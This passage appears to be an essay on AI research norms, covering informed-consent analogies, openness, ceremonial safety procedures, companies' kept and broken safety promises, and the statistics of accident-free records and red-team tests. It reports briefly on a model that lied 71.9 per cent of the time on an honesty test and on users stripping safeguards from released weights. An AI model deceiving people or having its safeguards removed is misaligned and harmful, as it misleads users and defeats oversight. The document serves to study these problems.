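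### What doctors owe their patients

Medicine has a norm that people keep even when it leads to worse results. When an adult capable of deciding refuses a treatment, doctors must normally respect the refusal, however sure they are that the treatment would help. A Jehovah's Witness, for instance, may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds and die as a result.

Eyal (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, reviews philosophers' justifications for requiring informed consent. The simplest is that it protects patients, who usually know their own interests best, from overconfident or neglectful doctors. That justification rests on results, so it can't explain why doctors should withhold a life-saving transfusion from a patient who refuses it.

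Since the 1970s, most writers on medical ethics have appealed instead to autonomy, a person's authority over her own life. Eyal finds problems with this appeal too. A patient may refuse a safe operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there may be no time to convince him otherwise. His decision is too uninformed to count as autonomous, yet doctors still may not operate on him by force. Autonomy also fails to explain why it is so much worse to examine a man's testicles for cancer without his consent than to study a mole on his cheek from across a desk, since neither does much to block his plans. So doctors follow a firm norm even though philosophers still dispute its basis. Researchers may likewise be surer that they should warn people about a known flaw than they are about which value explains why.

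The philosopher James Taylor argued that the supposed value of autonomy comes down to wellbeing, because information helps patients get what they want, and wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. If he is right, at least this part of the case from values belongs to the case from results. Lucie White (2013), in *Understanding the Relationship Between Autonomy and Informed Consent*, replied with the example of a man who thinks it wrong to eat meat. Someone serves him a delicious meal that contains meat, and he wholeheartedly wants to eat it. We should tell him about the meat so that he can act on his convictions, even though the news may not change his desire.

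Lucie White also argued that doctors have a special duty to inform patients, because patients depend on their expertise and can't easily check their work. Users depend on AI developers in much the same way. If a laboratory finds that its model sometimes invents legal cases, it owes that information to the lawyers who use the model, including those who would have used it anyway.

Doctors inherited a habit of withholding information from patients, not of seeking their informed consent. An ancient Hippocratic text, which Eyal quotes, told doctors to "Conceal most things from the patient". According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Informed Consent*, the duty to inform came from the law, not from the medical profession. Judges seem to have assumed that doctors who kept quiet were departing from normal practice, but those doctors were following a deeply rooted tradition. A follower of Hayek could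 have defended that tradition because it had lasted so long, while someone who asked what doctors owe their patients had grounds to reject it. The case from values can therefore count against an inherited norm as well as for one.

But the comparison with research has limits. Consent gives a particular person a veto, but nobody asks the pensioner whether a team may publish its voice-copying code, and an impact statement gives her no say. The comparison works better for people whose data researchers want to use, since researchers can often ask them, and for customers who rely on a developer's test results. A patient's consent also usually has no substitute, whereas a team that skips a formal two-week review may have taken care in some other way.

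### Objections and replies

An obvious objection to the case from values is that it doesn't tell anyone which procedure to adopt. MacIntyre describes how widely codes of truthfulness vary. Lutheran pietists taught their children to tell everyone the truth at all times, while traditional Bantu parents taught theirs not to tell it to unknown strangers, who might use it for witchcraft. Many people now learn to spare a great-aunt's feelings when she wants them to admire her new hat. MacIntyre thinks that all these codes acknowledge the virtue of truthfulness. Likewise, disclosure windows of 30, 90 and 120 days might all be compatible with honesty and care, so a laboratory that cites those values has not explained why it chose 90.

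A defender can reply that values still rule out some options, such as selling the flaw to criminals or never telling the maker. The research community needs to settle on one of the remaining options, and a researcher who has agreed to it has a reason to keep her word. This is a good reply, but it justifies only having some disclosure window and honouring the agreed one. To argue that 90 days is better than 60, the defender would have to find out how long repairs take and how many users are harmed in the meantime.

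Values also conflict with one another. A developer that wants to stop its model from showing people violent images may need workers to label thousands of such images to train a filter. Ashurst and colleagues report that workers who label data often have poor pay and conditions, and may see distressing material. Protecting users can then harm workers. Ashurst and colleagues also point out that protecting one group's privacy can harm another's, if methods that shield the subjects of a study make possible later research that intrudes on other people. Openness, which many researchers value highly, conflicts with nearly every habit that delays or limits publication.

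Counting results doesn't avoid such conflicts either. Someone who weighs an exemption from review can count the weeks it saves and the dangerous papers it lets through, but those counts don't determine how much delay is worth accepting to prevent a fraud. Hicks and Stapleford expect the members of any scientific community to keep arguing about its norms, and they don't see this as a sign of failure. The values come with no ranking, but we can still use them to identify the people to whom a developer has obligations. In the case of the filter, the developer could limit how much each worker sees, pay the workers properly, and publish their pay and conditions so that others can judge whether the compromise was fair.

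The most serious objection is that a procedure can display a value and still fail the people it should protect. MacIntyre's account helps explain how. Practices need institutions such as laboratories and universities, institutions need money and status, and pursuing these always threatens to corrupt the practice. Hicks and Stapleford say this has arguably happened in pharmaceutical research, where companies have sacrificed good science and human health for profit. Daniel Kuebler observes that intense competition for grants and posts, and closer ties to industry, make it harder for scientists to maintain virtues such as honesty. A company could easily publish a thorough-looking system card mainly to reassure its customers.

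When people follow a habit without caring about the value it stands for, the habit's defender can agree that the value gives it no support. It is harder to defend a habit that people follow sincerely but that fails. Reviewers who read every paper closely for years but miss every dangerous one have been conscientious. But caring about people includes wanting them to be safe, so if the reviewers learned of their record and changed nothing, it would be hard to believe that they cared much about the public. Eyal describes a comparable duty in medicine. A doctor who gives an excellent explanation, then discovers that the patient has misunderstood a serious risk, should make some effort to explain it again.

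This reply saves the appeal to care by making it depend partly on evidence. Honesty depends on evidence much less. A researcher who reports that test questions leaked into her training data has been honest even if nobody reads the report. Accountability requires that somebody can act on the report, but not that the report prevents any harm. Values therefore most firmly support truthful reporting of known flaws and test results. They support pre-release review less firmly, because its purpose is to protect strangers. A laboratory that continues such review because it cares about strangers also has a duty to find out whether the review protects them.

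## The case against the habits: openness, gatekeeping and ceremony

The researcher whose paper is waiting for review could reject both of her manager's answers. She might say that science has done well by publishing freely, and that openness upholds values at least as important as care. She might also suspect that the company holds papers back to protect its business, or reviews them mainly so it can say that it does. If she is right about all this, neither a good track record nor a value supports the review.

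Some people who raise these objections also support safety norms. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) drew on two workshops the institute ran with Partnership on AI. It recommended stricter publication norms and described at length how they could go wrong.

### Openness as the older habit

Scientists shared their methods and results long before anyone released a language model in stages. Newcomers to machine learning inherit the norm of sharing too, often with as little explanation as they get for the safety habits. Anyone who gives established rules the benefit of the doubt, as Hayek advised, should therefore be more suspicious of staged release than of open publication.

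Openness also has a track record. Cryptographers study a system as an attacker would and share their designs so that as many people as possible can look for weaknesses. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute thinks machine learning needs the same scrutiny. Without it, the institute says, researchers often can't reproduce each other's results, partly because papers leave out the code, the data or the number of training runs. Suppose a team trains a tumour-spotting program forty times and reports only the best run. An outsider with the team's code and data could discover this within days. Otherwise, it might go unnoticed until a hospital used the program on patients.

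Publication also lets critics correct the scientific literature, though their corrections may not reach everyone who read the headlines. In 2020 researchers pressed the publisher Springer to withdraw a paper that claimed to predict criminality from people's faces. Other researchers debunked a study that claimed to detect sexual orientation. The institute takes the second case as a warning, because the study still attracted wide media coverage and publication had made it look respectable.

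People cite honesty and accountability in favour of both openness and the safety habits, and some of the habits are themselves forms of openness. A system card or impact statement gives readers information that a developer might have preferred to leave out, so a believer in openness should welcome it. Openness conflicts with the habits that delay or limit publication, namely pre-release review, staged release and the disclosure window.

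Defenders of these habits reply that some releases are irreversible, mainly those of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), publishing weights helps research and makes flaws easier to detect, but nobody can recall all the copies or ensure they receive safety updates. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that users can remove a model's safeguards, or train it further on virology papers to help them build a biological weapon. It argues that developers should weigh drawbacks and benefits, without "an ideological commitment that weights should always be public".

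Openness earned much of its reputation in cases where people could correct mistakes later, but a later paper can't remove a dangerous model from the computers of people who have downloaded it. This is a good reply to the appeal to tradition, but it doesn't justify delaying most machine learning papers, because they don't release such a model.

Even for weights, the danger depends on what people can already get elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that developers should assess this added, or "marginal", risk. If a free model already writes convincing scam emails, withholding an equally good one will protect few people. A developer that wants to hold back a model should therefore explain what risk its release would add. But if each developer compares its model only with the last one released, developers may accept a series of small increases that add up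 to a risk they would have rejected in a single release.

### Who decides what to withhold

Suppose a company's researchers discover that its chatbot gives women worse medical advice than it gives men. A manager says that publishing the details could help people exploit the weakness and recommends a delay, and the paper never appears. Outsiders may never hear about this, and to those who do, it looks like a responsible precaution.

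The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warned that people with a stake in a model could use "alternative release strategies" as a loophole to suppress information without answering for censorship. It also warned that reviewers could exaggerate the harms of work by people from marginalised groups, and that stricter norms could shut out new researchers from countries where the field is young, who may not know what the major conferences expect.

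Commercial and safety motives are hard to separate because the same restriction can serve both. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report may have made the world safer, but may also have helped Anthropic stay ahead of its competitors. METR has the right to say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, which gives outsiders a judgement from someone who has seen the material.

A restriction can work even if its motive is selfish. A company that withholds instructions for making a poison still protects people, even if it only wants to protect its share price. Gatekeeping weakens the case from values more, since a company that hides embarrassing findings is hardly acting out of honesty or care. It can also distort the record on which the case from results depends, because outsiders are unlikely to hear about the useful papers that reviewers stopped, though they may hear about the dangerous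 ones.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed several safeguards. Publishers would keep a public list of rejected papers with the reasons, and authors who suspected discrimination could appeal to a second committee. Reviewers could also score a paper by multiplying the seriousness of each risk by its likelihood, rated from 0 to 5, and adding up the results. If impersonation has a weight of 3 and a reviewer rates its likelihood at 4, it adds 12 points. A paper whose average total exceeded a fixed limit might go to outside experts, face stricter conditions or be rejected. The institute also suggested tracking how often the process wrongly flags papers, which would document some of the harm review does.

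Scores like these give an author something specific to dispute, although whoever sets the weights and the limit still has most of the power. Researchers might resist the public list. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), a survey of 2,385 people involved in machine learning peer review, over 80 per cent supported publishing the reviews of accepted papers, but only 27.1 per cent supported releasing rejected manuscripts. A list of titles and reasons would reveal less than the manuscripts, so it might get more support.

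Restriction could also push risky research into what the institute called a "black market", where it would escape criticism. The institute thought this unlikely because researchers need recognised publications to advance their careers. But a university researcher can post a paper online the same day a conference rejects it, while a company employee usually needs her employer's permission to publish. Companies therefore hold most of the power to keep work from the public, and they also have the most to gain from misusing it.

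### Procedures that look responsible

In a 1977 article, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt the same formal procedures because outsiders expect them. A firm with a personnel department looks properly run, which helps it attract money, staff and trust even if the department does nothing for the firm's work. Meyer and Rowan called the beliefs behind such expectations myths, meaning that people take them for granted, whether or not they are true.

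When an expected procedure gets in the way of the work, organisations tend to keep it on paper while staff carry on as they think best. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Close inspection would expose the gap between procedure and practice, so managers avoid inspecting closely and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. They also judge the organisation by whether it carries out its procedures. A hospital may count the patients it treats instead of those it cures. Meyer and Rowan expected less decoupling where outsiders can easily judge the product, as they can with bread.

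Outsiders can't easily judge whether an AI model is safe, so safety testing is a likely place to find decoupling. For example, a laboratory might hire a red team, a group of testers who attack a model to find its dangerous behaviour. The team reports that the model helped with nine of 200 dangerous requests, and the laboratory prints the figure in its system card. The laboratory keeps the release date it announced a month earlier. Nobody had decided beforehand what figure would change that date. The testers may have been careful and their figure accurate, but the test didn't influence the decision it was supposed to inform.

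Real companies show some of the same signs. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies. The institute reported that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its danger thresholds to its release decisions. OpenAI's leaders could override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of its executives. Meta had a reasonable whistleblower protection policy but also enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

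Impact statements can become ceremonial too. In 2020 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute feared that they would turn into an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. It wanted authors to think about impacts before starting a project, when they could still change it, instead of waiting until just before the submission deadline.

Meyer and Rowan's account explains how a useless procedure could spread, but a useful one can spread in the same way. Patients like to see doctors wash their hands, for example, and washing also removes germs. The ceremony argument therefore gives us reason not to treat a habit's popularity as good evidence that it works, but it doesn't show that the habit is useless. A procedure that a company adopted for appearances can also come to constrain the company somewhat, because outsiders can quote its own words against it.

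This happened to xAI. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes cases collected by the Midas Project, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model for writing code. Critics could object only because xAI had published both the limit and the score.

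### How far companies have kept their promises

The most detailed count of kept promises covers eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House, beginning in 2023, including testing models before release, protecting their weights from theft and reporting on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

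The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13, although it had signed only about five months before the count ended. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The details fit Meyer and Rowan's account fairly well, since companies did best where compliance took little effort or was useful to them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing safety information because they had joined a government consortium. But Wang and colleagues found evidence that only seven took part in a forum that shared information about risks, and that only two shared non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind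 of risk named in the commitment.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against thieves. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The watermarking commitment had the highest average, 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no images or audio passed automatically. The true rate of compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53 per cent.

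More recent evidence suggests companies also change promises that become hard to keep. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. The institute's panel gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These grades average the opinions of experts who could weight the evidence as they chose, so small differences between companies mean little. The changes to the pledges are easier to check because they appear in the companies' own policies.

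Anthropic's policy change shows how commercial pressure can affect a safety rule. Its old policy required it to pause if a model reached certain capabilities before the matching safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". But Gallagher reports that he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. The company dropped the commitment in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

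A norm that nobody follows has no track record to judge, so this evidence doesn't show that the safety habits have failed. If a company abandons a pause rule before it has ever paused, we can't learn from its history whether pausing prevents harm. Medical trials face a similar problem when patients don't take their pills. Suppose a pill would prevent 40 infections in every 100 patients, but only half of them take it. Prescribing it to everyone will prevent only about 20, even though the pill works for those who take it.

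The compliance figures likewise suggest that asking companies to volunteer works poorly, but they don't show whether testing or pausing would work if companies did it. Comparing accident rates between companies that comply more and those that comply less wouldn't show this either. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent compliance, while the other companies averaged 41. But the members include some of the largest developers, whose models reach far more people, so they might have more accidents even if their precautions were better.

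According to the case from values, a broken promise matters even if no harm follows. A company that publishes a limit and then ignores it has misled the people who relied on that limit. Announcing a change is more honest, but it may still disappoint those who trusted the original promise.

### What researchers approve of

Defenders of the habits can point out that many researchers support them. In a 2019 survey, published in 2021, a strong majority of the machine learning researchers who responded thought that the field's institutions should review work for potential harms before publication and that the field should prioritize AI safety research.

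A larger survey suggests that researchers value openness as well. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues collected 4,260 responses from people who had recently posted AI papers online (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Most respondents agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source", and two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. Asked what worried them most, nearly a quarter mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse, the sort of harm that pre-release review is partly meant to catch.

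The answers from 2019 and 2024 are compatible. A researcher might want a review before every release and expect most models to pass. But her agreement with both principles doesn't show what she would do with a model that could help both vaccine designers and poisoners. O'Donovan and colleagues also left "open-source" undefined, so some respondents may have had published weights in mind and others the code and training data. They report no figure for pre-publication review, so their survey can't show whether support for it has grown since 2019.

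The respondents also don't represent the whole field. The team invited 99,516 authors and got usable answers from only about 4 per cent, and people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. More than three-quarters worked at universities or research organisations, whereas companies make most of the decisions about releasing the most powerful models.

Approval matters because people are more likely to follow a rule they accept, and a rule that most of them resent may soon become a formality. But the respondents were giving opinions on how researchers should behave, and few can have seen a fair comparison between reviewed and unreviewed work. If 90 per cent of them approved of a two-week review, a laboratory could probably introduce one without much protest, but it would still have to examine the papers to find out whether the reviewers were catching the dangerous ones.

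## How much a record without accidents can show

Suppose the laboratory adopts the two-week review, makes 40 releases over the next few years, and never hears of anyone being seriously harmed. Its managers will probably say that the review works. Their evidence is a clean record, a series of cases in which nobody observed the harm they were watching for. How strongly that record supports the review depends mostly on how many cases it includes and how often harm would have happened without the review.

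### What 40 clean releases rule out

We can assume for now that every release has the same chance p of causing serious harm and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that n releases in a row cause none is then (1 − p)^n. A run of 40 such releases would happen only about once in 7,500 tries if p were 20 per cent, but 45 per cent of the time if p were 2 per cent. After such a run, the managers can safely dismiss the higher risk but not the lower one.

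Statisticians conventionally use the 95 per cent upper bound, which is the accident rate p at which n releases would all be free of accidents only 5 per cent of the time. It solves the equation (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 40 releases the bound is about 3/40, or 7.5 per cent. Without the approximation it is 7.2 per cent.

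James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in a 1983 paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Keyhole surgery was spreading quickly, and some surgeons were reporting series of operations without any deaths or even complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above 3 per cent.

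The bound is the highest accident rate reasonably consistent with the record, and treating it as an estimate leads to errors. If one laboratory has had 40 releases without an accident and another has had 400, their bounds are 7.5 and 0.75 per cent. This doesn't show that the second laboratory is ten times safer, because the only known difference between them is the number of releases. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that such comparisons can be incoherent, and that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* adds that using the bound to be conservative can backfire in later calculations.

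### Whether the record favours the review

The bound limits how large the risk can be, but the managers claimed that review had reduced it. To test that claim, we have to compare two hypotheses. Suppose 2 per cent of releases would cause serious harm without review, and review either halves this to 1 per cent or does nothing. If review works, the chance of 40 clean releases is 0.99^40, or 67 per cent. If it does nothing, the chance is 0.98^40, or 45 per cent. The first chance divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, so the record is about 1.5 times as probable if review works as it is if review does nothing.

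That is weak evidence. Someone who initially gave review a 50 per cent chance of working should now give it 60 per cent. A sceptic who started at 10 per cent should move to 14, and an enthusiast who started at 90 should move to 93. Because these starting points affect the conclusions much more than the record does, people should state and defend them. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends this for any case where nothing has yet gone wrong: "It is better to be candid than conservative".

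A likelihood ratio of 10, which would raise an undecided person's confidence that review works to 91 per cent, requires about 227 clean releases. Even if review works, 1 per cent of releases still cause serious harm on average, so the laboratory has only a 10 per cent chance of getting through 227 without any. A single harmful release would cut the ratio from 10 to 5.

The calculation also assumes that 2 per cent of unreviewed releases cause harm, a figure the managers can't get from 40 reviewed releases.

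### When one failure outweighs a clean test

Developers can collect cases much faster by testing a model than by releasing it. In a common kind of safety test, they send the model a fixed set of dangerous requests, or prompts, and count the harmful answers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asked when a test with no harmful answers is stronger evidence than a test with exactly one. Kaur works for a security company, APIsec, so the result is worth deriving independently.

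Suppose the harm rate is either p or a lower rate, rp, where r is between 0 and 1. Each harmless answer is slightly more probable under the lower rate, by a factor of (1 − rp)/(1 − p). For small p, n harmless answers give a likelihood ratio of about e^(np(1 − r)) in favour of the lower rate. If one of those n answers is harmful instead, that answer is 1/r times as probable under the higher rate, and the likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate becomes about (1/r) × e^(−np(1 − r)).

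The two results are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the logarithms of these ratios are equal:

np(1 − r) = ln(1/r) − np(1 − r)

Solving for p gives

p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)),

which is Kaur's formula. For 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test called AdvBench, and a halving of the rate, p comes to 0.00133, or about one harmful answer in 750. According to Kaur, the clean test is the stronger evidence above this rate and the single failure is stronger below it. At a rate of 1 per cent, Kaur calculates, the clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale.

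The arithmetic is right but easy to misread. If the higher rate is 1 per cent, we should expect about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing only one favours the lower rate by nearly seven to one. The figure of 1.4 therefore compares two results that both count in the model's favour. The table below converts Kaur's figures into likelihood ratios.

| Higher rate (the lower rate is half of it) | No harmful answers in 520 | One harmful answer in 520 |
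|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.95 to 1 for the higher rate |

One harmful answer counts against the model only when the higher rate is below about one in 375, twice the crossing rate, as Kaur also notes. Within that range, a clean test outweighs a failure only when the higher rate is above one in 750, and even then the clean test shifts the odds by no more than a factor of two. At lower rates, the clean test becomes almost worthless as evidence, while the failure still counts strongly against the model.

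All this concerns how often a model does harm, not whether it can produce a particular dangerous answer at all. One failure that others can reproduce nearly proves that it can, while a test that finds no such failure is very weak evidence that it can't.

### Common harms and rare catastrophes

If a harm is ten times rarer, a test needs about ten times as many cases. Kaur calculates that a test with no harmful results needs 458 prompts to favour a harm rate of 0.5 per cent over one of 1 per cent by ten to one. It needs 4,602 prompts to favour 0.05 per cent over 0.1 per cent by the same ratio, and 46,049 to favour 0.005 per cent over 0.01 per cent. The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

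A developer can write more prompts much more easily than it can make more releases. A laboratory that makes 20 releases a year would need about 11 years to reach 227 without an accident, which would be ten-to-one evidence that review had halved a 2 per cent risk per release. It would need 230 years if the risk were one in 1,000, and about 2,300 if it were one in 10,000. Chatbots answer so many legal questions that a record could show within months that a habit meant to stop them from inventing legal cases works. A habit meant to stop a model from helping someone start an epidemic could work perfectly for decades without its record showing it.

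Severe harms also call for stronger evidence before a release, but they are the harms least likely to get it. Kaur supposes that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A regulator who starts undecided should then want odds of 100 to 1 that the model is safe. A test that finds no harm can provide those odds with 915 prompts if the harm rate in question is 1 per cent, but it needs 92,097 if the rate is 0.01 per cent.

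One way around this is to use a test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones. Kaur imagines a team of experts who, given time, can make 90 per cent of dangerous models misbehave but only 10 per cent of safe ones. The team is nine times as likely to fail with a safe model as with a dangerous one, so its failure is about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts would be at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. But if the team can also make 85 per cent of safe models misbehave, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail with a safe model. The team's attempt counts as one trial even if it involves 100 prompts, since each prompt builds on the answers to the last. Nobody can know the 90 per cent figure without trying the team on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur found that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

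The same idea could help with pre-release review. A laboratory could slip ten papers with known dangers in among those under review and count how many its reviewers catch, instead of waiting centuries for a disaster. It would soon find out if its reviewers were missing most dangerous papers, though not how common such papers are.

### What distorts a pooled record

Ten laboratories that each have 40 clean releases have 400 in total, which is more than 227. Pooling their records would solve much of the problem if the cases were independent and the laboratories recorded all of them, but neither is likely.

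Because laboratories copy each other's habits, they can all miss the same danger, for example by reviewing releases with a checklist that omits voice cloning. Kaur describes a standard correction for prompts written from shared templates, which also gives a rough estimate of how much this copying weakens the evidence. It divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for identical ones. With 520 prompts in groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the test provides about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.57 per cent to about 2 per cent. With 40 releases in five groups of eight and a ρ of 0.3, the record provides about as much information as 13 independent releases, and the likelihood ratio in favour of review falls from 1.5 to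 about 1.1.

Harm can also go unnoticed, because a fraudster does not tell the laboratory that he used its method. If only half of all serious harms are discovered, the upper bound after 40 releases with no known serious harm doubles to about 14 per cent, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.2.

Near misses are even easier to lose from the record, though they could supply evidence much faster than accidents. Suppose that for every release that causes serious harm, ten come close, and that review halves both numbers. Then 20 releases without a near miss would favour review as strongly as 227 without an accident. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) gives a climate science example of such a substitute measure. Nobody can repeatedly experiment with halting the ocean current that warms Europe, but if the danger depends closely on the level of carbon dioxide, people can track that instead.

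A laboratory has little reason to publish its near misses, since they are embarrassing and outsiders would not otherwise learn of them. After an accident, investigators search the files and nearly always find warnings. When no accident follows, similar incidents stay in the files, so nobody can tell whether those warnings were unusual. A useful register of near misses would have to include those from laboratories that never had an accident.

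People also tend to misread successful prevention. If a developer holds back a model for six months and nothing bad happens, critics can say the danger was imaginary, and the developer can say the delay averted it. The critics may win the argument only because everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay, and the developer may then drop a precaution that was working.

Finally, a disaster can remove the people who would have reported it. If one of the ten laboratories causes a catastrophe and closes, someone who later surveys the laboratories still operating will find 360 clean releases and no accidents. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to do a survey, so no record that people can read will ever include one. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence from our survival so far, but we clearly can't learn from experience of such a disaster. According to one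 account that Grace quotes, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, held that you don't know the jungle is dangerous until a tiger devours you. Waiting for harm in this way can work for a society that loses an occasional explorer, but not when a single disaster could kill everyone.

### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

Watson was arguing about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. It is perhaps the best-known case of a clean record after scientists took precautions. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Other scientists feared that gut bacteria carrying the virus's DNA might escape and give people cancer. Berg later wrote that he and his colleagues put off the experiments until they could be sure the risk was "nonexistent". No clean record could meet that standard,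 because 3/n never reaches zero.

In July 1974 Berg and others called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments, and researchers everywhere observed it. About 150 scientists met the following February at Asilomar, in California, and recommended that the work resume under precautions matched to the suspected danger of each experiment. These included physical precautions, such as secure laboratories, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to live in the wild. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the affected American research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976.

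Two of the founders, Berg and Singer (1995), wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had done "literally millions of experiments" in 20 years without incident, and that no one had documented any hazard to public health. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) put the number of experiments at hundreds of millions. Neither paper gives a source for its figure, but even three million experiments without an accident would put the upper bound at one accident per million experiments.

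That bound is an average over all the experiments, including many that nobody would now think dangerous. If one in 1,000 of those three million used a risky organism, the record contains 3,000 risky experiments, and the bound for them is one accident per 1,000. The record also includes only documented hazards. If an escaped bacterium gave a technician a week of stomach trouble, her doctor would probably not have traced it to the laboratory.

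Still, the record is good enough to reject the hypothesis that the ordinary experiments were very dangerous and the precautions did nothing. It does not help us decide whether the danger was real and the precautions contained it, or whether there was never much danger. We would expect millions of experiments without an epidemic under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, and it would stay close to 1 after another million such experiments under the same precautions.

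Some other evidence does favour the second explanation. The authorities loosened the rules in stages, and *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) dates the changes. In December 1978 the authorities issued a revised version of the original guidelines, which they had concluded were too strict. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the physical precautions for some experiments with E. coli K-12, the laboratory strain of bacteria used in about 80 per cent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain altogether. If the precautions had been holding back a serious danger, accidents should have followed. According to Berg and Singer, by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and pupils were doing some of them in high schools, but there was still no documented hazard.

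At least one precaution also turned out to be weaker than its designers believed. The geneticist George Church told Grace that he and his colleagues later tested the disabled bacteria and found that they could survive by feeding on the contents of ordinary E. coli that had broken open. That no epidemic followed despite this weakness suggests that there was little to fear from the experiments. And biologists discovered that species exchange DNA in nature, so the experiments were less novel than they had seemed.

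None of this shows that the experiments that stayed under restriction were safe. NIH exempted work it had come to think harmless, rather than lifting precautions at random, so the absence of accidents after an exemption is weak evidence about the organisms it left out. Berg told Grace that people who wanted to clone "really nasty things" needed very specialised equipment and facilities. For that work, a record without accidents could still mean either that the precautions prevented them or that the work was never dangerous.

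David Baltimore, one of the organisers of the Asilomar conference, told Grace that he didn't know whether the precautions would have averted trouble if the technology had been as risky as some feared. Grace points out that the answer depends on the kind of harm. Suppose organisms escape once a month and better procedures halve the number of outbreaks. If each outbreak causes a stomach ache, the procedures halve the harm, but if the first outbreak would destroy civilisation, they delay it by about a month. She suggests studying how often harmless organisms escaped from laboratories in the years after Asilomar, which would directly measure how well the precautions worked.

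In his 2004 article, Berg credited the Asilomar conference with "mitigating the perceived risks" and also endorsed the view that there had been no risk at all, which is consistent only because of the word "perceived". Asilomar is still a popular model for how scientists should handle a dangerous technology. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that its real legacy is scientific self-regulation, not the particular rules. But the lack of accidents is no better evidence for self-regulation than for the rules, because if the danger was small, that would explain the record in either case.

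The scientists might have learned that the danger was small without waiting for a record. Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, regretted in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules had not brought in specialists in infectious disease. Those specialists had a better idea of how unlikely E. coli K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. He nevertheless thought that uncertainty about a risk was "a compelling reason for caution" and that scientists should respond the same way next time. Berg likewise came to think that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks but had been sensible to be careful when they had no data. This may well be right, but it defends the decision by what they knew in 1975, so the millions of experiments without accidents that followed don't strengthen the defense.

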